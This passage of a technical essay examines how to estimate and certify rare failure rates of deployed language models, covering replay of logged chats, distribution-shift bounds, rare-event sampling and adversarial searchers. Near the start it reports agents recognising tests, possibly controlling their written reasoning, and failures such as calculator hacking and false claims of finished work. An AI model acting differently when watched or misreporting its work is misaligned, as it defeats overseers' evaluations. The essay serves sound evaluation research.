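A replayed conversation might fail to match real use even if every word is realistic, because the model could recognise it as a test and behave differently. In chat there was little sign of this. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 percent of the items in standard test sets. GPT-5.2 also mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in only 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones.

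The results differ for agents. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of them and Sol's in 2.8 percent. The rate in the original record was 0.76 percent, but several models produced that record, so the comparison isn't exact. The most likely explanation is that newer models are better at detecting small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

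This makes Astra's results harder to interpret. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replayed tasks and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53 percent. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57 percent, so the test awareness that Astra expressed doesn't explain its better record. Unexpressed awareness might still explain it, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that replay has the same problem with test awareness as fixed test sets, and that the company must keep checking whether the results still predict behaviour in real use.

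### Public conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

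Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more models. They found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts and real rates, and 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use, which include calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Such short conversations give a model few chances to misreport a long task.

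The graders used the model's full reasoning to judge whether it was being deceptive, but outsiders usually can't read that either. Without the reasoning, the average error for misaligned conduct in Williams and colleagues' WildChat test rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll saw the worst deterioration in the concealed-uncertainty category, where a grader has to know whether the model left doubts out of its answer.

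### Whether accurate forecasts mean stable inputs

The WildChat results suggest that ChatGPT's input distribution could have changed considerably and the forecasts would still have been good. Conversations from 2023 with much weaker models can't have the same distribution as conversations in 2026, yet they still gave forecasts within a factor of two or three on average. A failure rate is an average of $f_X(h)$ over many inputs, so it can stay nearly the same while the inputs change a great deal. If a model invents facts about as often when it discusses cooking as when it discusses history, replacing half the cooking questions with history questions will hardly affect the rate.

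The forecasts therefore support a narrower conclusion, that for common failures in ordinary chat over a few months, the inputs were stable enough in the respects that affected these 20 averages. This is still useful. An operator who wants to know before release whether a new model will invent twice as many search results can reasonably use a random sample of last month's chats in place of a complete distribution of human conversation.

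The same averaging offers much less protection when a failure is concentrated in a few kinds of input. Calculator hacking requires a calculation and a browser, so a modest change in how often the two occur together could change its rate substantially. (For failures too rare to appear in the sample at all, which OpenAI puts at fewer than one in 200,000 messages, replay gives no useful estimate.)

Williams and colleagues say that usage distributions are not fixed, and that readers should treat the forecasts as "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". Old prefixes could become unrepresentative because of, among other things, new applications, world events, new tools and connectors, seasonal habits and changes to privacy rules. Unlike the others, changes to privacy rules can alter which conversations the researchers may replay without altering what anyone asks.

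A replay forecast therefore predicts about how often the model will fail if people keep sending similar inputs. That condition held well enough from one model to the next in the part of ChatGPT that the study covered. But there are no old inputs of the right kind to replay for a coding agent that has just gained the ability to keep notes between tasks, or for a bank's new customer-service agent.

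## How exactly the distribution must be known to certify rare failures

Replayed conversations predicted common failures fairly well even though the inputs had changed. A much smaller change could invalidate a claim of one failure in a million, and a short calculation shows how small.

### The total variation bound

Let $P$ be the distribution that a tester samples from and $Q$ the distribution in real use. Suppose the model's chance of failure $f(x)$ on any given input is the same in both. The two failure probabilities then differ by

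$$p_Q-p_P=\sum_x\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)f(x)$$

Inputs that are rarer in real use than in the test can only make this sum smaller, so leaving them out never lowers it. Each of the other inputs adds most if the model always fails on it, which means $f(x)=1$. If $A$ is the set of inputs that are more common in real use, then

$$p_Q-p_P\le\sum_{x\in A}\big(Q(x)-P(x)\big)=Q(A)-P(A)\le d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the most by which the two probabilities of any event can differ. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the same limit in the other direction.

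A tester can therefore get a bound for real use by adding $d$ to the bound from the test. Three million draws without a failure limit the failure probability under the test distribution to one in a million. The table shows the resulting bound for real use at various distances. The distances in the last two rows are minimums implied by figures given earlier.

| Distance between test inputs and real inputs | Bound on real failures, per million |
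|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| One in a million | 2 |
| One in a thousand | 1,001 |
| 19 percent (ChatGPT messages in July 2024 and July 2025) | 190,001 |
| 34 percent (customers' messages from people and from GPT-4o) | 340,001 |

More testing reduces only the part of the bound that comes from the test. After 30 million draws without a failure, the bound in the first row would fall to 0.1, but the bound in the last row would still be about 340,000.

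A tester who knows only the distance between the test distribution and the real one can't rule out a failure rate as large as that distance. Suppose five in a million real inputs are of a kind that the test distribution never produces, and the model fails on all of them. These failures will never appear in testing, however many inputs the tester draws, but the real failure rate is at least five in a million. So unless the tester knows where the failures lie, certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million requires a test distribution within about one in a million of the real one.

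*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls a standard bound of this kind over-pessimistic because it lets the errors fall on any set of inputs. That criticism matters when engineers know something about the failures. If they could show that a coding assistant fails only on large migrations, they would need to know only how common those are, and all other changes in its inputs would be harmless. But they would also have to show that it almost never fails on anything else, and testing that requires an input distribution too.

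### A rare region that becomes common

Suppose a coding assistant's only fault is that when two files in a folder have names that differ only in capitalization, it overwrites one with the other. Such folders appear in one in ten million inputs from the test distribution, so the failure probability on that distribution is 0.1 in a million, a tenth of what the claim allows. A tester who draws three million inputs has a 74 percent chance of never seeing such a folder.

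The company then releases a product that tidies shared office drives, where people have named files carelessly for years. The share of inputs with these folders rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. The assistant now fails 10 times per million uses, so the claim is wrong by a factor of ten. The model hasn't changed, and the test result was correct for the test distribution.

Almost nothing else needs to have changed. If all other inputs keep their relative frequencies, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 9.9 in a million, so no category of use, however defined, gains or loses more than 0.001 percentage points. An operator who tracks the shares of coding, writing and translation would see nothing unusual. The operator would probably learn of the problem only after release, from failures that occur about once in 100,000 uses, and only if users notice that a file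 is missing.

A bound on the ratio between the real and test distributions is more forgiving than a bound on their difference. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely in real use as in the test, the real failure probability is at most $c$ times the tested one. A company that could justify $c=100$ would need to show a failure rate of at most one in 100 million on the test distribution. That takes about 300 million draws without a failure, which is expensive but conceivable. Justifying $c=100$ is harder, because a new product can bring inputs that the old one never received, and then no value of $c$ is large enough. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay has the same limit, because better sampling of old conversations won't reveal risks from a model's new abilities if those conversations don't bring them out.

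### Why samples can't confirm such closeness

Comparing samples of test inputs and real inputs may not show a company whether the two distributions match. Suppose there are $10^{30}$ possible conversations, all equally likely both in testing and in real use. The distance between the two distributions is then 0. If the conversations instead fall into two halves in some way that nobody knows, and tests draw only from one half and real use only from the other, the distance is 1, the largest possible. In both cases, a company that collects a million test conversations and a million real ones will almost certainly get two million different conversations. It can't distinguish the two cases unless it knows something about how the conversations divide.

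*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) examines how many samples are needed to compare two unknown distributions over $n$ possible items. Its test counts how often items repeat within each sample and how often an item from one sample appears in the other. If the distributions are the same, repeats between the samples should be about as common as repeats within them. The method fails when nothing repeats, because every count is then zero whatever the distributions are.

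Large enough samples will contain enough repeats, but the required size grows with $n$. Batu and colleagues cite a lower limit proportional to $n^{2/3}$ for any method that assumes nothing about the distributions' structure. If each input consisted of just 60 yes-or-no choices, there would be about $10^{18}$ possible inputs. Ignoring constant factors, the limit would then be $10^{12}$ samples, or more than a year of ChatGPT messages at the mid-2025 rate. Real inputs involve far more than 60 such choices.

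Even that calculation underestimates the number of samples needed, because it assumes the company only wants to tell identical distributions from clearly different ones. Test inputs never match real use exactly, so the company has to tell a small distance from a large one. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) gives a requirement of roughly $n/\log n$ samples for this. For the inputs with 60 choices, that is tens of thousands of years of ChatGPT messages. These figures also assume fixed, fairly large distances, and a distance of one in a million is much harder to detect.

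The company needs a guarantee that the distance between the two distributions is no larger than some amount. Conversations have structure and people can read them, so it is possible to sort them by topic or ask a judge to pick out the real ones. But these methods can only show that the distributions are at least a certain distance apart.

Precision would be a problem even with a perfect judge. If two distributions differ by one in a million, no judge can beat chance by more than one in a million when it sees one example from each. To measure the judge's success rate that precisely, the company would need about 250 billion comparisons.

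Learning theorists can also compare the distributions only on the sets of inputs where two models from some limited class could disagree. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, explain that nobody can estimate the full distance between arbitrary distributions from finite samples, and that the resulting bound on a model's error is loose anyway. The narrower distance can be estimated from finite samples, but in their list of results, the bounds that use it still include another term that can't be estimated from the data. It is also unclear whether a language model's failures form a simple enough set for this distance to help.

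### Rare outputs from random inputs

Direct sampling is slow even when a tester knows the distribution exactly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to lead to failures and then correcting for the imbalance. Several groups have developed similar methods for language models.

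In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small model outputs a particular target token, when the true probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models had one, two or four layers. Each model reads a random text and outputs the next token to which it assigns the highest probability, so only the input is random. They specified eight input distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, and in each one every token is independent of the others. They found the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

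Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which means they search for inputs that lead to the target token, draw many of them, and reweight them to match the original distribution. If the inputs that produce the token have a total probability of one in a million and the tester draws them half the time, each gets a weight of about two in a million, and the average over all draws is about one in a million.

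To calculate the weights, the tester has to know how probable each input is. With old logs, the environment's probabilities can cancel, but here the tester changes the inputs, so the inputs' probabilities stay in the formula. A tester who thinks an input is a hundred times rarer than it is will give it a weight a hundred times too small. Wu and Hilton can calculate these probabilities because their inputs are strings of random words, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular request after forty turns of conversation.

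Wu and Hilton also tried a method that does not search for rare inputs. They recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which turns $n$ records into $n^2$ artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain random sampling. It could still be useful where a search is hopeless. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given output would be practically impossible, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

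Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that moves through the activations in stages instead of searching the inputs, but they too tested small models on specified distributions.

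A tester can estimate very small probabilities in stages. If a tenth of inputs pass a first threshold of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, then one in a million pass six thresholds, and the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this method to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long response, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate.

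Eshra and colleagues built their own distribution to sample from. They drew random numbers and converted them into a string of tokens, using the vocabulary of another language model. The estimated risk varied substantially with which other model they used. They present their results as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also relies on a chosen distribution when it estimates error rates of 0.1 to 0.01 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent.

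Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could replace the real distribution with one "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment. Suppose the wide distribution picks 100 tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, so that each text has a probability of $10^{-500}$. A text that makes up a thousandth of real use is then $10^{497}$ times more common in deployment than in the test, and under the ratio bound, the estimated failure probability would have to be below $10^{-497}$ to rule anything out. A better wide distribution would favour plausible text, but an unusual input could still have a tiny probability under it.

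### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to predict what will happen with many more. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's output shows some unwanted behaviour. The queries are drawn at random from a distribution, and the model's output for each query is also random.

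The highest of these probabilities rises regularly as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest, on a suitable scale, and extend it. On their model, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent is multiplied by 0.75, so it should be −4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about −3.4 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, although none of the first 1,000 queries did so more than once in a million.

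They tested this on requests, written by a language model, for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the real one 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent across all the settings in that experiment. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but smaller tests with sampled outputs also worked well. They had similar success when they varied the system prompt and tested whether the model would choose a power-seeking answer.

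Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for such a long extrapolation, but a rate forecast at one in a million could be one in 100,000. The forecasts also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the same line would give longer forecasts, but Jones and colleagues lacked the resources to check any.

The method assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the risk rises smoothly towards the extreme, which could be false in the file-name example. Folders with clashing names make up one in 100,000 inputs in the new product, so a test of 1,000 queries has a 1 percent chance of including one. If the model is safe on all other folders, the ten worst queries in the test probably won't reveal the problem, even though the test came from the right distribution.

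### Rare outputs from one fixed input

A model that is usually safe on a given input may fail occasionally because its outputs are random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and collected 10,000 responses to each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 responses per request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once.

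To estimate such probabilities more efficiently, Angell and colleagues make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful outputs more often. They sample responses from the copy and use importance sampling to correct for the difference. The weights depend only on the two models' output probabilities, so the method needs no input distribution. It matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

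The result is $f(x)$ for one input, but calculating a failure rate also requires $D(x)$. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 0.9 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. If one user in 100,000 used that rewording and the rest used the original, the failure rate would rise from about 0.9 to about 2.8 in a million. The tester would therefore need to know how often people use each of two sentences with nearly the same meaning.

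The sensitivity to wording also suggests that failure regions can have very irregular boundaries, so comparing distributions only on simple sets of inputs may not be enough. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) provides weaker evidence that inputs matter more than output randomness. On a fixed set of prompts, a model failed 5.5 percent of the time at the minimum randomness setting and 7.6 percent at a much higher one. Those failures were common, so the relative importance of inputs and randomness may be different for rare ones.

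Given a distribution of queries, Angell and colleagues can combine their estimates to predict the worst risk among queries they haven't tested. Their predictions were accurate when they randomly split the reworded requests into a test set and a deployment set, which guarantees that both come from the same distribution. They leave longer conversations to future work and note that these would require a simulated user. The simulator's accuracy would then limit the accuracy of the distribution over trajectories.

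### People who look for failures

Most changes in how people use a model don't particularly favour the inputs on which it fails, which is the main reason to think the total variation bound is too pessimistic in ordinary use. But some people deliberately search for those inputs, and when they succeed, the added probability falls on failures, as the bound assumes. Wu and Hilton give this kind of search as a reason to care about inputs that never occur in training.

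Let $a$ be the share of inputs from people who are searching for failures, $s$ their success rate per input, and $p_0$ the failure probability for everyone else. The overall rate is

$$p=(1-a)\,p_0+a\,s$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a searcher, and one in 1,000 of those causes a failure. Searchers then add 0.1 failures per million inputs. One of them finds an input that works half the time and publishes it. Other searchers switch to it, and searchers' share of all inputs doubles. They now add 100 failures per million inputs, a thousand times as many as before, even though ordinary users behave the same way. When the company fixes the weakness, the rate drops and searchers look for another one.

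The discovery of a dangerous input can't be predicted from earlier logs, where the input may have had a frequency of zero for a year because nobody had thought of it. Logs from after the repair are also misleading, because they contain many attempts that no longer work and none of the ones that will work next. When people search for failures, the frequency of dangerous inputs depends on whether the model fails on them, unlike with unintentional faults. A new model with different weaknesses will therefore receive different inputs from these searchers, even if it is no weaker overall.

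One reply is that it may be possible to model searchers' effort even though nobody can predict which inputs they will use. A company could fix a type of searcher and a number of attempts, then estimate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how long they resist a burglar with particular tools. The rating doesn't depend on how common burglars are.

The work of Jones and colleagues comes close to this. Their simulated searchers can make a limited number of attempts but don't learn from the results, and the forecasts predict how the risk grows with the number of attempts. In another experiment, a tester with a fixed amount of compute had to choose between many attempts by a model that used less compute and fewer attempts by one that used more. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making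 the choice that was most often right. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. So it is partly predictable what a known kind of effort will yield.

Real searchers learn from results and invent new methods. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to resist one search method generally gives weak protection against others, so a good rating against one kind of searcher may be weak evidence of resistance to another. Jones and colleagues warn that a search in the wrong place can miss a behaviour entirely, and that attackers may adapt to the model. Attempts by different people aren't independent, because a single success can spread to thousands of users within a day.

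An effort model is therefore most useful for comparing two models, or for deciding whether a defence has made a known kind of search take more effort. To get a failure rate per use from it, the company would also have to forecast $a$ and $s$, which depend on publicity, on what people stand to gain, and on discoveries nobody has made yet. The forecast would have to be accurate to support a claim of one failure in a million. If one input in 10,000 comes from a searcher, a success rate of 1 percent is enough to reach that limit.

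## Reliability claims that do not rest on one fixed distribution

A company that can't defend a single input distribution can still make a claim about reliability. It can let the distribution vary within stated limits, do without probabilities, or restrict the product until its use becomes predictable. Each of these either weakens the guarantee or limits what the product can do.

### A range for each category of use

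Suppose an operator sorts a log of $M$ tasks into categories, and $m$ of the tasks fall into one of them. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, gives a range for the probability that the next task will belong to that category. It works as if the operator had added $s$ imaginary tasks to the log. If a share $t$ of these belong to the category, the estimate is $(m+st)/(s+M)$. The operator doesn't know $t$ and lets it run from 0 to 1, so the range is

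$$\frac{m}{s+M}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{m+s}{s+M}$$

The table shows the ranges for a log of 98 tasks.

| Category | Range with $s=2$ | Range with $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Seen 10 times | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Never seen | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.09 |

The ranges narrow as the log grows. With $s=2$, a category that is missing from a log of two million tasks has a probability of at most about one in a million. But the ranges account only for the log's limited size, so if people start using the assistant differently next month, a category's true share can fall outside its range.

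The choice of $s$ matters most for categories that nobody has seen. Walley suggested 1 or 2, but Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found that 2 is too small in an example with four redundant components. An analyst expects three components to fail together in 1.5 percent of failures, and then sees 36 failures in which this never happens. With $s=2$, the estimate drops below 0.1 percent, which they consider much too fast. They suggest letting $s$ range from 1 to 10 in this example, where the upper value is the number of ordinary failures the analyst would need to see before halving the upper estimate for the kind not yet seen. By the same rule, an operator who would want 1,000 uneventful tasks before halving the upper estimate for deleted projects would set the upper value to 1,000.

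To get a failure rate, the operator combines the range for each category's share of demands with the failure probability in that category. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *More Agents, More Reliable?* how an uncertain profile affects the result. In their system, three language models read a web page about a chemical and vote on which official hazard statements it lists. The researchers estimate the failure probability at 0.1 to 3.4 percent for chemicals with one hazard statement and 4.4 to 6.9 percent for chemicals with several. If exactly a fifth of demands concern the first group, the overall failure probability is 3.6 to 6.2 percent, a width of 2.64 percentage points. If that share can be anywhere from 5 to 35 percent, the width grows to 3.82 points, with a range of about 2.9 to 6.7 percent.

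They chose this profile without measuring it. Measuring it would have been awkward, because sorting a chemical into one of the two groups requires its number of hazard statements, which is part of what the system is supposed to find. They also tested only nine chemicals, each ten times per model. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, the range for the voting system became 4.8 to 40.7 percent, so the small number of chemicals mattered far more than uncertainty about the profile.

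Errors in classifying logged tasks are a more basic problem. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proved that if a classifier can mistake any category for any other, however rarely, the imprecise Dirichlet range for a category's probability stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. The model allows for almost every starting opinion, including near-certainty that all tasks belong to one category. A single task from another category would refute that opinion if labels were perfect, but when they can be wrong, someone who holds it firmly enough can dismiss every contrary label as a mistake. Usage studies mostly rely on imperfect classifiers, so to get a narrower range an operator has to rule out such extreme opinions in advance, which makes the result depend partly on the operator's judgement.

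### Categories that nobody has named

A category that nobody has named gets no range. The operator could add a category called "anything else", and it would get a range of 0 to 0.02 after 98 tasks with $s=2$. But that range would be the same whether the 98 tasks were all alike or all different, even though we should expect more new kinds of task when the log is varied.

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, propose an alternative that accounts for variety. They picture a wheel on which each category occupies one unbroken segment. The $n$ observations are points that divide the wheel into $n$ slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall into each slice. A new category can fit only between points that belong to different categories. If the log contains $k$ categories, there are at most $k$ such gaps, so the probability that the next task belongs to an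 unseen category is between 0 and $k/n$. For 98 tasks of 20 kinds, the upper end is 0.20. If every task is a different kind, the upper end is 1. Complete conversations almost never repeat, so the method gives no information about them until someone groups them into categories.

A developer may care only about new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The paper tests the method on recorded coding sessions whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. Using an automated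 judge for most of the labels cut the number of sessions that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

Ten percent is 100,000 times one in a million. The method also requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, or from a test distribution whose ratio to it is known and bounded. It can therefore account for failures that nobody has anticipated, but it doesn't work when the deployment distribution is unknown.

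### The worst case within a stated distance

A company can also claim that its failure rate stays below a limit under every distribution within some distance of the one it observed. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) make this kind of claim about prediction sets, sets of possible answers that should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 95 percent. They enlarge the sets until that share holds under every distribution within the chosen distance.

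One measure they consider is based on the chi-squared divergence between the observed distribution $P$ and a future distribution $Q$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}$$

This is the average squared relative change in an input's probability, so a value of 0.01 means that probabilities typically change by about 10 percent. If the failure rate under $P$ is $p$, their result implies that the rate under $Q$ is at most

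$$p+\sqrt{\chi^2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $\chi^2$ at 0.01, the limit is about 101 failures per million, whereas the total variation bound could allow tens of thousands per million after a change of this size. But to keep the worst case at one in a million, the company would need a failure rate of about one in ten billion under the observed distribution, and to show that, it would need about 30 billion draws without a failure.

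The formula's caution about rare failures is justified. In the example of folders with clashing file names, the failure rate rose a hundredfold, yet the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.001. A company that allows for typical changes of about 3 percent must therefore also allow for a hundredfold increase like this one.

The guarantee fails if the real change is larger than the company assumed. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of distance a longstanding problem and describe their own method of estimating it as a heuristic. They also cite evidence that even careful attempts to reproduce a distribution can fail. Researchers built new versions of two standard image tests by following the original procedures, and models' error rates rose by 50 to 100 percent.

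Changes in what people ask chatbots can be large too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared the opening messages of English conversations in WildChat using MAUVE, a score that is near 0 for very different collections of text and near 1 for very similar ones. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later periods, and 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. An operator about to enter a new region should therefore allow for a big change. But MAUVE compares texts after a program has turned them into numbers and grouped them, so the operator can't convert the score into a value for the formula above.

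Inputs that were impossible under the observed distribution are worse still, because they make the chi-squared divergence infinite. Cauchois and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring changes only in the model's error scores. Their guarantee can then cover new inputs if the model's errors on them resemble its earlier errors, which nobody can check before the inputs arrive.

It may be easier to agree on a set of groups than on a distance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates how a model performs on the worst subpopulation of a given size, with subpopulations defined by chosen attributes. The log of 100 million tasks averages 0.2 failures per million. If task type is the only attribute, the worst 1 percent consists of all 100,000 large migrations and 900,000 smaller tasks, and averages about 10 failures per million. The failure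 rate would not exceed that figure in any future mix where no type becomes more than 100 times as common as in the log, as long as the failure rate within each type stays the same. The estimate doesn't account for clashing file names, because nobody recorded file names as an attribute.

### Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about where the data come from. Suppose a coding assistant lists the files that might contain a bug, and an error means that the bug turns out to be in some other file. The company wants errors in a share $\alpha$ of cases. A setting $\alpha_t$ controls the list for case $t$, and lower values give longer lists. Below 0 the list contains every file in the project, and above 1 it is empty. Once the programmer has found the bug, the program updates the setting:

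$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, each error lowers the setting by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

The setting can't drift far. Below 0, the list contains every file, so an error is impossible and the setting rises. Above 1, an error is certain and the setting falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since the setting changes only through these updates, their sum can't be large either, and dividing by the number of cases $T$ gives

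$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If the setting starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so after 10,000 bugs the error rate must be between 8.2 and 11.8 percent. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it still holds if users change their habits, if the model's earlier outputs affect later inputs, or if an opponent chooses each bug to defeat the assistant.

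Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, using ranges meant to contain each day's volatility 90 percent of the time. Over two-year periods, the ranges' success rate stayed close to 90 percent. Ranges that didn't adapt failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

A target of one error in a million is much harder to use. With the same step size, the number of errors can exceed its target by about 200 at any time, so the bound guarantees a rate below two in a million only after 200 million cases. After an early error, the rule takes about a million successes to return to its earlier setting, and for nearly all of that time the assistant keeps the error rate low by listing every file in the project, which is unhelpful. After a long run of successes, the rule keeps shortening the list until errors occur, because it is designed to reach the target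 rate, not to minimize errors.

A low long-run average error rate also doesn't rule out a single catastrophic failure. One error in ten million cases changes the average by one in ten million, whether the assistant missed a file or deleted a company's only copy of its customer database. The rule responds only after an error, which is too late if the first one is unacceptable. It also requires the outcome of every case, so unnoticed failures would lead to wrong adjustments.

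*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that controlling the average too strictly causes needless changes in list length even when the data are i.i.d. If errors occur independently in 10 percent of cases, their number over 10,000 cases will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30 by chance. A rule that must keep the count closer than this will lengthen the lists after an unlucky run and shorten them after a lucky one, although the right length never changed. The paper proves that a company can largely avoid this problem by letting the average over $T$ cases miss its target by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but not by requiring a limit that shrinks faster.

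Users may care more about reliability this week than over the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops error-rate bounds for shorter periods that adapt to how fast the data change. An earlier short-term result by Gibbs and Candès required the user to know the size of the change, among other assumptions that rarely hold in practice. But a bound on the error rate counts minor and serious errors equally, even over a short period.

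### Narrowing the deployment

A company can also restrict the product until it is defensible to assume a single input distribution. Suppose a bank offers an assistant for lost cards. It fixes the system prompt and gives the model only two tools, one to look up a customer's cards and one to block a card. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones and ends after the model's third reply.

The fixed prompt keeps most of the first input constant. The tools return only the bank's own records, so outside web pages cannot reach the model. Starting each session fresh makes it more plausible to treat sessions as independent trials, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues require for HIP-LLM.

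The limit on turns reduces the model's influence on its own inputs. If two models' outputs differ at most 1 percent of the time, cutting conversations from 20 turns to three lowers the largest possible difference in any event's probability from about 18 percentage points to about 3. The limit also makes old logs more useful. The earlier reweighting example required 260 million logged conversations of 20 turns, but would require only about six million with three turns.

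The bank can now list the assistant's operations and count them, much as Musa's engineers did for Fone Follower. But customers still write whatever they like, and a data breach could change what they write about within a day. A customer whose session has ended can open another and paste in the old conversation, which brings back the history the reset was supposed to remove. Thieves may also try to talk the assistant into blocking someone else's card.

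The bank can enforce the limit on tools in software, but if it limits the topics only through the system prompt, the model may not always comply. If one session in a thousand falls outside the profile and the bank knows nothing about how the assistant performs there, the overall failure rate could be 1,000 per million. To claim a failure rate of one in a million, the bank would have to show that fewer than one session in a million falls outside the profile, or that the assistant reliably passes such sessions to a person.

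Customers also lose the option of disputing a payment through the assistant. They have to go elsewhere, and whatever goes wrong there won't count against the assistant.

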